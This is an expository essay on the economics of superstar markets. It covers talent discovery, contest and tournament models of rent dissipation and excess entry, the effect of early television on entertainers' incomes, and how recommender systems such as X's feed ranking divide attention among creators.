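Rosen assumes that everyone already knows how good each performer is. Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, studies what happens when employers can learn this only by trying a performer out. In this model, a performer's talent becomes public as soon as they have worked. Newcomers can't afford to pay for their own trial, and they can't commit to staying with an employer at an agreed wage.

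A film studio that tries an unknown actor loses money if the actor flops but gains little if the actor becomes a star, because rival studios will bid up the star's wage. Studios therefore compete too hard for familiar actors and try too few new ones, which leaves mediocre veterans in roles that newcomers should have taken.

Autor illustrates this with films that cost $4 million each. Actors' talent ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and a film is as good as its star. Actors can make up to 16 films, and would earn nothing outside the industry. Newcomers' talent averages 50, so studios break even on them if each point of talent brings in $80,000. Actors who turn out to be above 50 keep working because they are better than the average newcomer.

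If newcomers can pay $1.5 million for their first role, studios can afford to try more people. The value of each point of talent falls to $50,000, and actors now need a score of at least 80 to keep working.

| | Newcomers can't pay | Newcomers pay $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest talent kept on | 50 | 80 |
| Share of films starring a newcomer | 12% | 25% |
| Average film quality | 72 | 80 |
| Pay of the best star per film | $4 million | $1 million |
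| Expected career gain for a newcomer | $15 million | $0 |

The best actor is equally good in both cases but earns four times as much in the market that is worse at finding talent. High star pay can therefore result partly from a failure to discover talent. In the model, charging newcomers solves the problem because they can all pay. In practice, only people with rich parents or generous lenders could pay, so performing would be a poor way for people without capital to gain status.

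*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* later found signs of the same problem. It uses four decades of performance records from one such market to estimate that more than a fifth of the experienced workers hired by new employers were worse, at the time of hiring, than the average recent newcomer.

Online creators can often publish without a studio's money, so a first attempt costs much less than in Autor's example. But Autor notes that attention can be the only resource needed to discover talent. The first viewers of an unknown creator risk wasting their time, while later viewers benefit from what the first ones reveal. The same problem arises in setting how much a recommender explores, meaning how often it shows people little-known items to learn whether they are good.

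### The arrival of television

The best direct evidence on audience size comes from American television. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, used the gradual opening of local stations in the 1940s and 1950s as a natural experiment. Before television, successful entertainers typically performed for a few hundred people at a time. Early stations mostly had to film live and close to their antennas, so a new station gave local entertainers a much bigger audience. In an earlier draft, Koenig estimated that the top entertainers' audiences nearly tripled.

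Koenig compared changes in places that gained stations with changes over the same period in places that didn't. The data come from censuses from 1940 to 1970 and cover actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets. Earlier tests had failed because they needed a measure of talent. Koenig avoided that problem by testing only whether a larger potential audience changes earnings in the way Rosen's theory predicts.

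About 4% of entertainers earned enough to be in the top 1% of American wage earners. A local station raised that share by about 4 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The number earning between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, though the estimate is also consistent with no change. The number earning between the 25th and 90th percentiles fell, and the number in low-paid work rose.

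Employment also fell by about 13% in places that could receive a television signal, including those where nobody filmed programmes. This estimate is much less precise than the one for top incomes, with a margin of error running from almost no decline to a decline of more than 20%.

The government ranked places for stations largely by fixed characteristics such as population, which makes it less likely that stations opened where entertainers' incomes were going to rise anyway. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, found an error in its model of how signals travelled. It stopped issuing licences for four years, and some places that were next in line lost their expected stations. Koenig used these places as a placebo test and found that top entertainers' incomes did not rise there, as they should have if local growth were responsible. Doctors, engineers and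 managers in towns that did get stations saw no similar rise either.

The end of local filming strengthens the result. After the videotape recorder appeared in 1956, stations could show programmes recorded elsewhere, and production moved to national centres. By the 1970 census, the towns with early stations no longer had the extra top earners. This suggests that the gain came from local entertainers' access to a larger audience rather than from a lasting local boom, which would not have ended when filming left.

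The career of Korla Pandit, an organist with a regular programme on a Los Angeles station, followed the same course. Readers of the local television guide voted Pandit the local personality who most deserved national recognition. Pandit later tried to become nationally famous but failed, and by the 1960s was reportedly teaching piano and playing at mall openings and concert halls.

Koenig also checked whether stars had moved to towns with stations, and found that migration explained little of the effect, at most a quarter. Television did not mainly reward a new kind of performer, since about 60% of the people listed as television stars in 1950 had already been in the top tenth of earners in 1940. This fits Rosen's theory, but it also fits Adler's, because those people may already have been popular. The experiment shows that bigger audiences concentrate income, but not how much of a star's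 advantage came from talent.

The results also apply only where one good performer is much better than two average ones. Koenig says in the American Economic Association article *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023) that two mediocre comedians are "just not nearly as rewarding" as one good show. Even in entertainment, the change from television to recommenders may matter, because a local station offered everyone in town the same few programmes, while a recommender can send different viewers to different creators.

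The census recorded wages only up to a limit, so it doesn't show exactly how much the highest earners made. The study also doesn't follow most of the entertainers who left, so it can't show whether they found better jobs or lost work they loved. Autor's slides include estimates from an earlier draft, which found that each additional television station people could watch reduced ticket receipts at local county fairs by about 5% and receipts from their shows by about 6%. Receipts from carnival attractions didn't fall, so television seems to have taken business mainly from the live entertainment it could replace.

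Above all, Koenig didn't measure what viewers gained. Families who had rarely seen a leading comedian could now watch one at home every week, and Koenig notes that a full welfare account would include the value of this wider access. Stars' pay doesn't measure that value, because advertisers funded American stations and viewers didn't pay for each programme. The same draft found that doubling an entertainer's audience raised pay at the 99th percentile by only about 11% to 12%. Viewers may have gained far more than the stars did, or they may have gained little because the live shows that television replaced were nearly as good.

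## How contests draw in too many people and too much effort

High pay at the top attracts many people who will never earn it. A welfare estimate should count the money and time they spend trying, as well as the star's income and the audience's enjoyment. Economists study this spending with contest models, in which people commit effort before anyone knows who will win. Depending on the contest, the waste ranges from nothing to the full value of the prize.

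### Paying by rank inside a firm

A company's president may earn three times as much as a vice-president, even though a promotion doesn't triple anyone's ability. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explain the president's salary as a prize that makes people work harder for years while they are still junior.

In their model, two equally able workers each decide how much skill to acquire. Output equals skill plus luck. The worker with the higher output receives W1 and the other receives W2, whatever the margin. Each worker keeps acquiring skill until

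cost of one more unit of skill = (W1 − W2) × the increase in the chance of winning from that unit.

Only the gap between the prizes affects effort. Adding $1,000 to both would make the job more attractive, but nobody would work harder.

For example, suppose two workers compete, and each unit of skill adds $100 to a worker's output. Skill gets steadily more expensive to acquire, so the 100th unit costs about $100 and the 150th about $150. One more unit raises a worker's chance of winning by half a percentage point. If the winner gets $20,000 and the loser nothing, an extra unit is worth $100 to a worker, so each acquires 100 units at a total cost of $5,000. Each produces $10,000 of output and receives $10,000 on average, or $5,000 after paying for the skill.

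If the firm raises the top prize to $30,000, each worker acquires 150 units. Output rises to $15,000 each, but the cost of skill rises to $11,250, which leaves only $3,750. A rival firm could attract these workers by offering a smaller gap. Competition between firms therefore moves the gap to where the last unit of skill costs as much as it adds to output. Lazear and Rosen conclude that pay by rank is then as efficient as pay by output, provided the workers don't mind risk. When luck matters more, skill has less effect on who wins, so the gap has to be larger.

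Attention markets lack two features that make this result possible. First, the firm sells the loser's output as well as the winner's, whereas a streamer whom nobody watches produces little for anyone else. Second, the firm sets the gap between winners' and losers' pay, and it loses applicants if it makes the gap too big. No employer sets the gap on a music chart, which depends on how listeners divide their attention.

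*Attention Markets, Reward Curvature, and the Case for De-Weaponizing the Information Sphere*, a conceptual note, argues that ranking systems can turn a small difference in effort into a large difference in reach. Slightly more effort wins a few early reactions, which the system counts as a sign of relevance, and it then shows the post to many more people. Over some range, each extra unit of effort brings more reach than the last, so contestants put too much effort into getting noticed. The note does not measure this effect.

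### How a contest can use up its prize

The economist Gordon Tullock studied contests in which each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. Someone who spends $2 of a $10 total has a 20% chance. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, applies models of this kind to lobbying, lawsuits and competition for grants.

Let V be the prize, x one contestant's spending and Y everyone else's. The contestant expects to gain

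V × x/(x + Y) − x.

An extra dollar raises the chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)², so it is worth spending until

V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

If n equal contestants all spend x, then Y is (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Substituting these gives

x = (n − 1)V/n².

Together they spend (n − 1)V/n, and each gains V/n² on average. With a prize of $1 million, the figures are:

| Contestants | Each spends | All spend | Each gains on average |
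|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $990,000 | $100 |

If anyone can enter for $100, people keep entering until the average gain, $1 million/n², falls to $100, which happens at 100 contestants. They spend $990,000 on competing and $10,000 on entering, or $1 million in all. The winner gains $990,000 and the other 99 lose $10,000 each, so the contestants as a group gain nothing. Economists call this rent dissipation, which means that the costs of trying to win a prize use up its value.

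A contest with few contestants can be just as wasteful. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, point out that only two people will enter if the entry cost is just under a quarter of the prize. In the example above, each would pay almost $250,000 to enter and then spend $250,000 competing, so together they would still spend nearly the full $1 million.

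Contestants put less into competing when each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) shows that in a Tullock contest with n contestants, where cost rises with effort to the power γ, competing uses up (n − 1)/(γn) of the prize. If cost rises with the square of effort, that share is never more than half, however many people compete. But the profit that remains attracts more people. Cornes and Hartley calculate that four contestants with this squared cost use up 37.5% of the prize by competing, and between 85.5% and 100% once entry costs are included.

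Large differences in ability can reduce the waste. Cornes and Hartley consider one strong contestant facing a very large number of weaker ones. If each dollar the strong contestant spends has twice the effect of a rival's, total spending is 75% of the prize. If it has ten times the effect, the strong contestant wins 90% of the time and total spending is only 19% of the prize. A singer with a large following might have such an advantage over newcomers, but may have won that following in an earlier contest that was much closer and in which contestants spent more.

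*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) identifies another limit on waste. In contests that consist of several battles, such as a best-of-five match, expected effort never uses up the whole prize, but the upper limit on the share it uses up approaches 100% as the minimum number of battles grows.

### Too many contestants

In *Winner-Take-All Markets*, the opening chapter of *The Winner-Take-All Society*, Frank and Cook (1995) argue that these markets waste talent as well as money. Each entrant reduces everyone else's chance of winning but has no reason to count that loss when deciding whether to enter.

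An invented example shows how large the problem can be. A singing contest pays $1 million to the best singer, and viewers watch only that singer. The singer's value to viewers is proportional to quality, reaching $1 million for a perfect singer. Each entrant's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and perfect, and nobody knows their own quality beforehand. Each entrant gives up a year's wage of $50,000.

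With n contestants, each expects to win $1 million/n. People enter until this falls to $50,000, which happens at 20 contestants.

An extra contestant raises total welfare if the expected improvement in the winner's quality is worth more to viewers than the wage that contestant gives up. The best of n draws has an average quality of n/(n + 1), so viewers get an average of $500,000 of value from one contestant, $667,000 from two, $750,000 from three, $800,000 from four and $833,000 from five. The fourth contestant adds $50,000, which equals the wage given up, and the fifth adds $33,000, so total welfare is highest with three or four contestants.

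The twentieth contestant wins $50,000 on average but adds only about $2,400 to the value viewers receive. The rest comes from reducing the other contestants' chances of winning, which is called business stealing.

The table repeats the calculation for lower wages. Net value is what viewers receive minus the wages that contestants give up. The prize cancels out because it passes from the audience to the winner.

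| Wage given up | Number who enter | Best number | Net value with free entry | Net value at best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 20 | 3 or 4 | −$48,000 | $600,000 |
| $5,000 | 200 | 13 | −$5,000 | $864,000 |
| $50 | 20,000 | 140 | −$50 | $986,000 |

The example leaves out any enjoyment contestants get and any use they have for their training after losing. It also assumes they judge their chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that overconfidence always draws in more entrants.

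### When time has almost no other value

In the example, overcrowding matters no less if automation closes other careers. Each contestant gives up less, but when the wage falls to a tenth, ten times as many people enter, so the total given up is still $1 million. At every wage, free entry uses up slightly more than the contest's whole potential benefit.

The total that contestants give up falls only when no one is left to enter. Suppose only 1,000 people could take part, and each would give up a $50 wage. All of them enter, giving up $50,000 in total for a performance worth about $999,000. The net value of $949,000 is only about 4% below the best possible. If their time had no other value, each extra contestant would slightly improve the winner's quality and give up nothing, so there could not be too many contestants.

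By closing careers, automation would lower the wage that contestants give up, but it would also add to the number of potential contestants. Whether it would make overcrowding better or worse therefore depends on how far wages fall compared with how many people are ready to compete. A partial fall in wages could bring in many more people without reducing the total loss. This is conjecture about a future economy, based on a simple model.

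People with few other uses for their time may also compete harder. In Corchón's version of the Tullock contest, if contestants' time is worth half as much, they put in twice as many hours, so the total value of the time they spend stays the same. Two streamers competing for a weekly prize of $1,000 would each put in $250 worth of time, which is 25 hours if an hour is worth $10 and 50 hours if it is worth $5. At $1 an hour the formula gives 250 hours, but a week has only 168. Well before that limit, the streamers would be giving up sleep, so their remaining hours would become more valuable again. They might also start competing by spending money on equipment and promotion.

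A person's time can be valuable even when their wage is low. Someone with no job offers may still be the best person to look after a child or an elderly parent. Wages can also fall because customers have no money, and a teacher's hour may then be worth much more to pupils than the teacher is paid for it.

### A laboratory test

In *Excess entry in an experimental winner-take-all market*, Fischbacher and Thöni (2007) tested the overcrowding argument in a setting where they could calculate the best number of entrants. People in groups of 7 or 11 decided at the same time whether to enter a market. Anyone who stayed out received 40 or 50 points with equal probability. One randomly chosen entrant won a prize, and the others got nothing. The points were chances in a lottery for real money.

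The prize grew as more people entered, because a larger field tends to have a better winner and attract more public interest. The prize was 100 points with one entrant, 130 with two, 155 with three and 175 with four. A second entrant added 30 points to the prize but gave up 45 on average by entering, so the group did best with one entrant.

Self-interested players should enter in greater numbers than that. Each entrant could expect about 52 points if three entered but only about 44 if four did, compared with 45 for staying out. In every equilibrium of the game, the expected number of entrants is between 3 and 3.8, whether the group has 7 members or 11.

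Each person played ten rounds, with different people each time. The actual number of entrants averaged 4.11 in groups of 7 and 5.32 in groups of 11. When four people in a group of 7 enter, the average across the whole group is 310 points, compared with 370 when only one enters.

Fischbacher and Thöni also asked participants how many others they expected to enter. These guesses were right on average, so false beliefs about the number of rivals don't explain the excess entry. Attitudes to risk didn't explain it either. The researchers conclude that at least some participants got something from entering besides the expected winnings. If they enjoyed taking part, the 60-point loss overstates the loss of welfare.

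The increase in larger groups is relevant to automation because it suggests that more potential contestants can worsen overcrowding even when the alternative pays the same. But participants risked only a few minutes' earnings, and people committing years to a contest may choose more carefully.

The experiment didn't test how much effort people put in after entering. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites several laboratory studies in which contestants together often spent more than the prize was worth. That can't happen on average in the basic Tullock model, because anyone who expected to lose money could spend nothing instead.

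### When effort is worth something

Corchón distinguishes contests that produce nothing useful, such as a fight over monopoly rights, from contests that produce something useful, such as competition in research. Someone concerned with total welfare would stop many contests over monopoly rights but might subsidise research contests.

The same distinction applies to the Tullock contest with 100 contestants. They break even as a group, so society loses the $1 million that someone paid for the prize, unless their effort benefits others. If each dollar spent on competing gives viewers 60 cents' worth of better performances, viewers gain $594,000 and society's net loss is $406,000.

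The kind of effort therefore matters. Rehearsal can improve a performance, whereas promotion may only change which of two equally good performers people see. Even the benefit of rehearsal can be small. If 100 performers rehearse and everyone watches only the winner, 99 of the improved performances have no audience. If spectators also care how close the contest is, the runner-up's effort has value too. Payments to a platform for a better place in its list are only transfers, like the royalties that artists give up in Discovery Mode.

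Training can be useful after a contest ends. A singer who never finds an audience may become a good music teacher. That benefit would shrink if machines took over teaching as well, but contestants might still value the skill for its own sake.

Enjoyment offsets some of the cost of competing but also attracts more people. In the singing contest, suppose everyone gets $10,000 worth of enjoyment from a year of performing. Entry now stops when expected winnings fall to $40,000, at 25 contestants instead of 20. Because the contestants are all alike, the extra entry cancels the benefit, and they again gain nothing as a group. If tastes differ, people who enjoy performing more than the last person to enter come out ahead. Someone who would perform even without a chance of winning isn't wasting anything by competing.

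### Competing for status itself

Sometimes the prize is the rank itself. One way to measure status is to count the rivals below a person and subtract those above. If ten contestants finish in order, the first has a status of +9, the second +7, and so on down to −9 for the last. The total is zero, as it is when one champion has +9 and nine equal runners-up have −1 each. By this measure, effort can only redistribute status, so any benefit to society has to come from what the effort produces or from the pleasure of making it.

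In *Contests for Status*, Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007) ask how an organiser should divide contestants into status categories to get the most output. The top category should always contain exactly one person. If high ability becomes rare quickly towards the top, as in a bell curve, many categories are best, though they find that two still produce at least half as much output. When status comes only from money, two categories are best. Because the organiser in this model wants output, a ranking that makes people work hardest isn't necessarily good for them.

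Ed Hopkins and Tatiana Kornienko studied status contests between consumers in *Running to Keep in the Same Place* (2004). In their model, each person divides their income between ordinary goods and a visible good, and cares about how their spending on the visible good ranks against others'. Everyone spends more on the visible good than they would if rank didn't matter. But richer people still spend more on it than poorer ones, so people rank in order of income and the extra spending improves nobody's rank.

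In their model, people in a richer society are worse off at any given income, because their neighbours spend more on rank. Greater equality can also hurt the poor, because when incomes are closer together, a person can overtake more people by spending a little more, so everyone competes harder. If this carries over to an automated economy, public payments that make everyone comfortable could leave people competing harder for rank. *Polycentric status contests* takes up Hirsch's argument about positional goods and warns that the institutions that produced economic growth may be badly suited to managing this competition.

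### One top prize or several?

An esports organiser with $1 million in prize money can give it all to the winner or divide it among the leading players. Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela analysed this choice in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2001), assuming that contestants know their own ability but not their rivals'. A second prize encourages middling contestants but gives the strongest ones less to gain from coming first. If each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last, a single prize produces the most total effort. If each extra unit is harder than the last, several prizes can produce more.

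The answer changes again if people decide only whether to take part, not how hard to try. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) finds that when taking part costs everyone the same, many equal prizes bring in the best contributions. For example, if taking part costs $5,000, a budget of $1 million would just cover 200 people's costs, and the organiser should award somewhat fewer than 200 prizes.

Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, reach the stronger conclusion that, in their model, making prizes more unequal or adding contestants always reduces effort. The model assumes that contestants are equal, that each additional unit of effort is harder than the last, and that contestants can't recover their effort if they lose. An earlier abstract of the work, Strack (2017), *Turning up the heat*, specifies that everyone also has complete information.

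A steeper contest produces less because it makes effort more uneven. Suppose the cost of effort in dollars is the square of the number of units. One contestant who bears a cost of $10,000 supplies 100 units, whereas four who bear $2,500 each supply 200 units in total. In this type of contest, equal contestants' total costs match the prize money on average if the lowest-ranked gets nothing. Putting the same money into a single large prize therefore leaves their total cost unchanged but reduces what they produce.

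Viewers who watch only the best performer may not mind intense competition, because 100 units of work from one person may please them more than 50 from each of four. Softer competition is more clearly better when people use everyone's work, as they do with nurses or teachers.

Other models give different results. In *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025), contestants choose both how hard to work and how risky their performance will be. A single top prize produces the most effort, even when each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. Letting contestants choose their risk may fit attention markets better, since creators can take risks by trying an unusual format. *Search Contests* (2026) studies people who make several attempts and keep the best, as a musician might record many takes. An extra rival makes them hold out for a better result when each attempt takes little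 effort, but discourages them when each takes a lot.

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, find no robust theoretical basis for the claim that unequal ability also discourages effort in single-round contests. In some standard models, differences in ability can raise total effort. People often assume the opposite because they expect weaker contestants to give up, which lets stronger ones relax.

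In *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, Klein and Schmutzler (2021) studied contests with several rounds, comparing repeated small prizes with one large prize that took earlier performance into account. In their experiment, the large prize produced more effort, as theory predicted, but the difference was smaller than expected. The large prize intimidated contestants who were behind, whereas those who had lost a small prize tried harder in the next round than leaders who had made the same initial effort.

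Limiting the top reward is another option. *Attention Markets, Reward Curvature, and the Case for De-Weaponizing the Information Sphere* describes a 2026 study by Jasmine Yu Hao and Yele Ma of a 2018 cap on Chinese actors' pay. Before the cap, streaming platforms bid against each other for a few stars who attracted large audiences, which raised costs and reduced profits. Hao and Ma's estimates suggest that platforms then competed less for advertising audiences and more for subscribers, through the quality of their programmes. The lower pay itself only moved money from actors to platforms, so any gain in welfare would have to come from better programmes or from fewer people giving up other work to try to become stars.

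## How recommender systems divide attention

In a Tullock contest, a fixed formula turns each contestant's spending into a chance of winning. Online, the attention creators get for their effort depends largely on how a recommender ranks their work. Different ranking methods can give the same creators very unequal or fairly even shares of attention.

### From thousands of posts to one feed

The social network X documents its recommender in unusual detail. X (2026) describes how its "For You" feed mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from strangers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of code that X released in August 2026, gives the numbers.

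The system starts by gathering a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the viewer follows, which it keeps in memory. To find promising posts from other accounts, it uses one neural network to turn the viewer's history into a list of numbers and another to turn each post into a list of the same length. It multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the results and keeps the posts with the highest totals. If a viewer's numbers are 2 and 1, a post with 3 and 0 gets 6, and a post with 1 and 2 gets 4.

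This descends from collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar tastes have liked. *Artificial intelligence recommendations* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024) explains the standard version, which starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Typically, only 1% to 5% of the cells contain a rating. The method gives every user and item a few numbers, adjusts them until their products come close to the known ratings, and uses them to predict the missing ones. A new item has no ratings, so the method has no data from which to predict who will like it, which engineers call the cold start problem.

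X's system then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. For each remaining post, a larger model predicts about sixty responses, such as the chance that this viewer will like it, reply to it, share it or report it. The system combines the predictions into one score:

score = the sum of (weight × predicted probability) over all the responses.

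In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of replying to it, which adds 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 to the post's score. Another post has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, which adds 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17. The second post ranks higher, although the viewer is less likely to like it. But a 0.1% chance that the viewer would report the second post would lower its score by 0.234 and drop it below the first.

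The weights apply to the system's predictions of what the viewer will do, not to counts of what other people have done. Some users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Past popularity helps a post only if it leads the model to predict a better response from the viewer.

The system then adjusts the scores. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%. This stops one prolific creator from filling the feed. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep only 75% of their score, which favours creators who already have followers. The system also pushes down posts that are too similar to one another. It selects 50 posts but shows 35, because final checks for problems such as spam and violence remove some.

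X says it has eliminated hand-engineered features and most rules of thumb, but its staff still choose these weights and discounts and change them often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick interprets a release from around the start of December 2026 and puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" at 55.72, up from 43.2 in August. A creator's reach can therefore change from month to month even if neither the work nor the audience does.

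Outsiders should be careful about drawing advice from such releases. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reports that users responded to an earlier release with long threads on how to go viral. The computer scientist John Thickstun objected that the released code couldn't support their conclusions. The August code gives much more detail, but outsiders can't tell from the weights alone what the trained model will predict for a particular post.

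Finally, the system adds the viewer's responses to the history it uses to build later feeds, and platforms retrain their models on such records. The records show how people responded to what the system recommended, but not how they would have responded to everything else.

### Where language models enter

X adapted its ranking model from Grok-1, a language model made by xAI. Grok-1 predicts the next word from the words before it. The ranking model works similarly, but it predicts a person's next responses, mainly from a record of their past behaviour.

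Language models also read the posts. X has a separate service that sorts posts by topic and looks for spam and rule-breaking. According to Mick, Grok now labels posts that push people to reply, and X states in its description of the label that predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's rank. Mick could not confirm that this change was already in force, because one of the switches is missing from the public code.

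Recommender systems that analyze content could help new creators in particular. A system that understands a song's lyrics or a video's subject can predict who might like it before anyone has responded, which eases the cold start problem. But the system can tell little about a song's quality from a description, so it still has to recommend the song to some listeners to see how they respond.

### How feedback magnifies luck

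Preferential attachment is a process in which those with more attention are more likely to receive the next unit of it. The simplest example is the Pólya urn. Applied to attention, it starts with two equally good creators who have one view each. Each new view goes to one of them with a probability equal to that creator's share of the views so far.

The two creators have an equal chance of getting the first new view. Whoever gets it then has two of the three views, and so has a two-thirds chance of getting the next one. After two new views, the chance that the first creator got both is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that the second creator got both is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance that each got one.

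The same holds for any number of new views, n. Any particular order in which the first creator gets k of them has a probability of k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives

probability that the first creator gets exactly k new views = 1/(n + 1).

Every final split is therefore equally likely. With 100 views in total, a 99–1 split is as likely as 50–50, and there is about a one in five chance that one creator ends up with at least 90. The shares also stabilize over time, because each new view shifts them less as the total grows. An observer who arrives late would see a stable gap in popularity and could easily mistake it for a difference in talent.

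Stronger reinforcement produces a more extreme result. Suppose the chance of getting the next view is proportional to the square of a creator's views. After the first new view, the leader is ahead two to one and has a 4/5 chance of getting the next. At three to one, the chance is 9/10. The creator who lost the first coin toss has a 54% chance of never getting another view. In the long run, one of the two always gets nearly all the views. If reinforcement is weaker than proportional, as when the chance depends on the square root of views, the effect of early luck fades and the two shares become equal.

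New creators also keep arriving in a real market. Herbert Simon showed in 1955 that if a fraction α of new views goes to newcomers and the rest follow existing shares, the number of creators with k views falls, for large k, in proportion to k raised to the power −(1 + 1/(1 − α)). The power-law exponent, 1 + 1/(1 − α), describes how fast very large audiences become rare, so a lower exponent means more concentration at the top. If newcomers get 10% of new views, the exponent is about 2.1, and audiences twice as large are about 4.3 times as rare. If they get half, the exponent is 3, and audiences twice as large are 8 times as rare.

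In the Music Lab experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how much luck affects a song's popularity when real people choose among songs of differing quality. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) reports the results. More than 14,000 people visited a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads.

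When people could see one another's choices, downloads became more unequal, and it became harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects grew when the website listed songs in order of downloads. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. But "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who chose independently, ranked first in one group whose members could see one another's choices and 40th in another.

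In a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking. Most songs then moved towards their false positions, though the very best eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, which suggests that misleading popularity rankings harm listeners as well as the displaced musicians.

The Music Lab experiment provides evidence about social influence, not recommenders. Participants in the same world saw the same download counts, and the website did not predict their individual tastes.

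### Trying out newcomers

Exploration, or trying out little-known items on people, reduces the effect of early luck. If the two creators in the Pólya urn each began with 100 views instead of one, the first creator's final share would have a 95% chance of falling between about 43% and 57%, rather than being equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Recommending an unknown song is worthwhile if later listeners gain more than the first listeners lose. Suppose listeners rate a familiar song 6 out of 10, while an unknown song has a one in ten chance of being a 9 and is otherwise a 2. The unknown song averages 2.7, so each trial listener loses 3.3 points on average. If 20 listeners are enough to reveal which kind of song it is, their expected loss is 66 points in total. Each later listener has a one in ten chance of gaining 3 points, or 0.3 points on average. The trial is therefore worthwhile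 if more than 220 later listeners would like that sort of music. A recommender that serves millions should try many unknown songs, but it has less reason to try songs by creators whose potential audience is tiny.

The August version of X's code could lift one post per feed to around 15th or 16th place for exploration, if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people had seen the post. According to Mick's reading of the later release, the follower limit is 50,000 and the trial is restricted to people who read the post's language. The higher limit makes many more creators eligible, but the smallest accounts may have to compete with much larger ones for the same place.

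The code also contains a more selective method, which was switched off by default. It gives each unknown post a range of plausible like rates, draws one number at random from each range, and shows the post with the highest draw. A post with few views has a wide range, so it is sometimes shown even if its average is low. As responses come in, the range narrows and the system stops showing posts that people don't like.

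### Why recommenders need not concentrate attention

Unlike the urn, which has one shared tally of popularity, a recommender can give each person a different ranking. If it sends folk fans to folk singers and metal fans to metal bands, an artist's lead in one group won't necessarily carry over to the other.

*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, July 2026) compared ranking rules in a fully simulated social network. A thousand artificial users spent 30 days publishing, commenting and reacting. Their connections were fixed, and a few users had many more than the rest. Each feed held up to 12 posts, and posts expired after 36 hours. Users picked posts from their feeds at random, so no creator was better than any other. The researchers ran each version ten times.

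The Gini coefficient measures how unequally exposure is divided among creators. It is 0 when every creator gets the same exposure and approaches 1 when a single creator gets it all.

| Ranking rule | Creator Gini | Creators shown at least once | Posts shown at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 0.32 | 99.6% | 38.5% |
| Most popular first | 0.85 | 29.2% | 1.8% |
| Liked by similar users (collaborative filtering) | 0.26 | 100% | 99.4% |
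| Most popular first, favouring followed accounts | 0.73 | Nearly 100% | 74.3% |

Under the popularity rule, a post's reactions in its first two hours had a correlation of 0.98 with its later exposure. Those reactions were random, so the rule amplified early luck, much as the urn does. Under collaborative filtering, the correlation was close to zero.

The last row of the table shows the advantage of being well connected. When the popularity rule gave priority to followed accounts, nearly every creator reached somebody, but the best-connected creators gained most. Their posts reached up to 40 percentage points more of the population than under a newest-first feed that also favoured followed accounts. Under the ordinary popularity rule, success did not depend on connections. A newcomer's success may therefore depend on luck under the ordinary rule, but when followed accounts get priority, newcomers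 may have to compete with an established elite.

These gaps vary with the set-up. Longer feeds spread attention more widely. In longer simulations, more creators had a lucky post, and attention became less concentrated under the ordinary popularity rule than under the version that favoured followed accounts. A bigger weakness is that the artificial users had no tastes. Collaborative filtering found "similar" users among those who had reacted at random, which scattered its recommendations. On real platforms, as Morini and colleagues acknowledge, collaborative filtering often over-exposes popular items. The simulation shows that a recommender can spread attention widely, but not whether people would enjoy the result.

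Another simulation, which Calvano and colleagues review from their own earlier work, gave buyers real preferences and found the opposite effect on concentration, with the recommender turning some products into superstars. Buyers without the recommender inspected products one at a time in random order, at a cost. The others each received one recommendation from a collaborative filter and could accept it or keep searching. Random search already spreads buyers widely, so a system that directs them can easily increase concentration.

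Buyers still gained up to 6% compared with searching alone, because they searched less and found better matches. Sellers raised their prices by up to 16%, and beyond a certain point, giving the recommender more data helped sellers more than buyers. A streaming service with a flat subscription has no price per song to raise, so the loss from higher prices may be smaller there. Training the filter on data that its own recommendations had produced raised concentration further, but this effect was secondary.

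In a further test, a rule required the platform to recommend the same products to everyone. Prices fell, but the matches between buyers and products became so much worse that buyers lost overall.

### Variety for one person and for everyone

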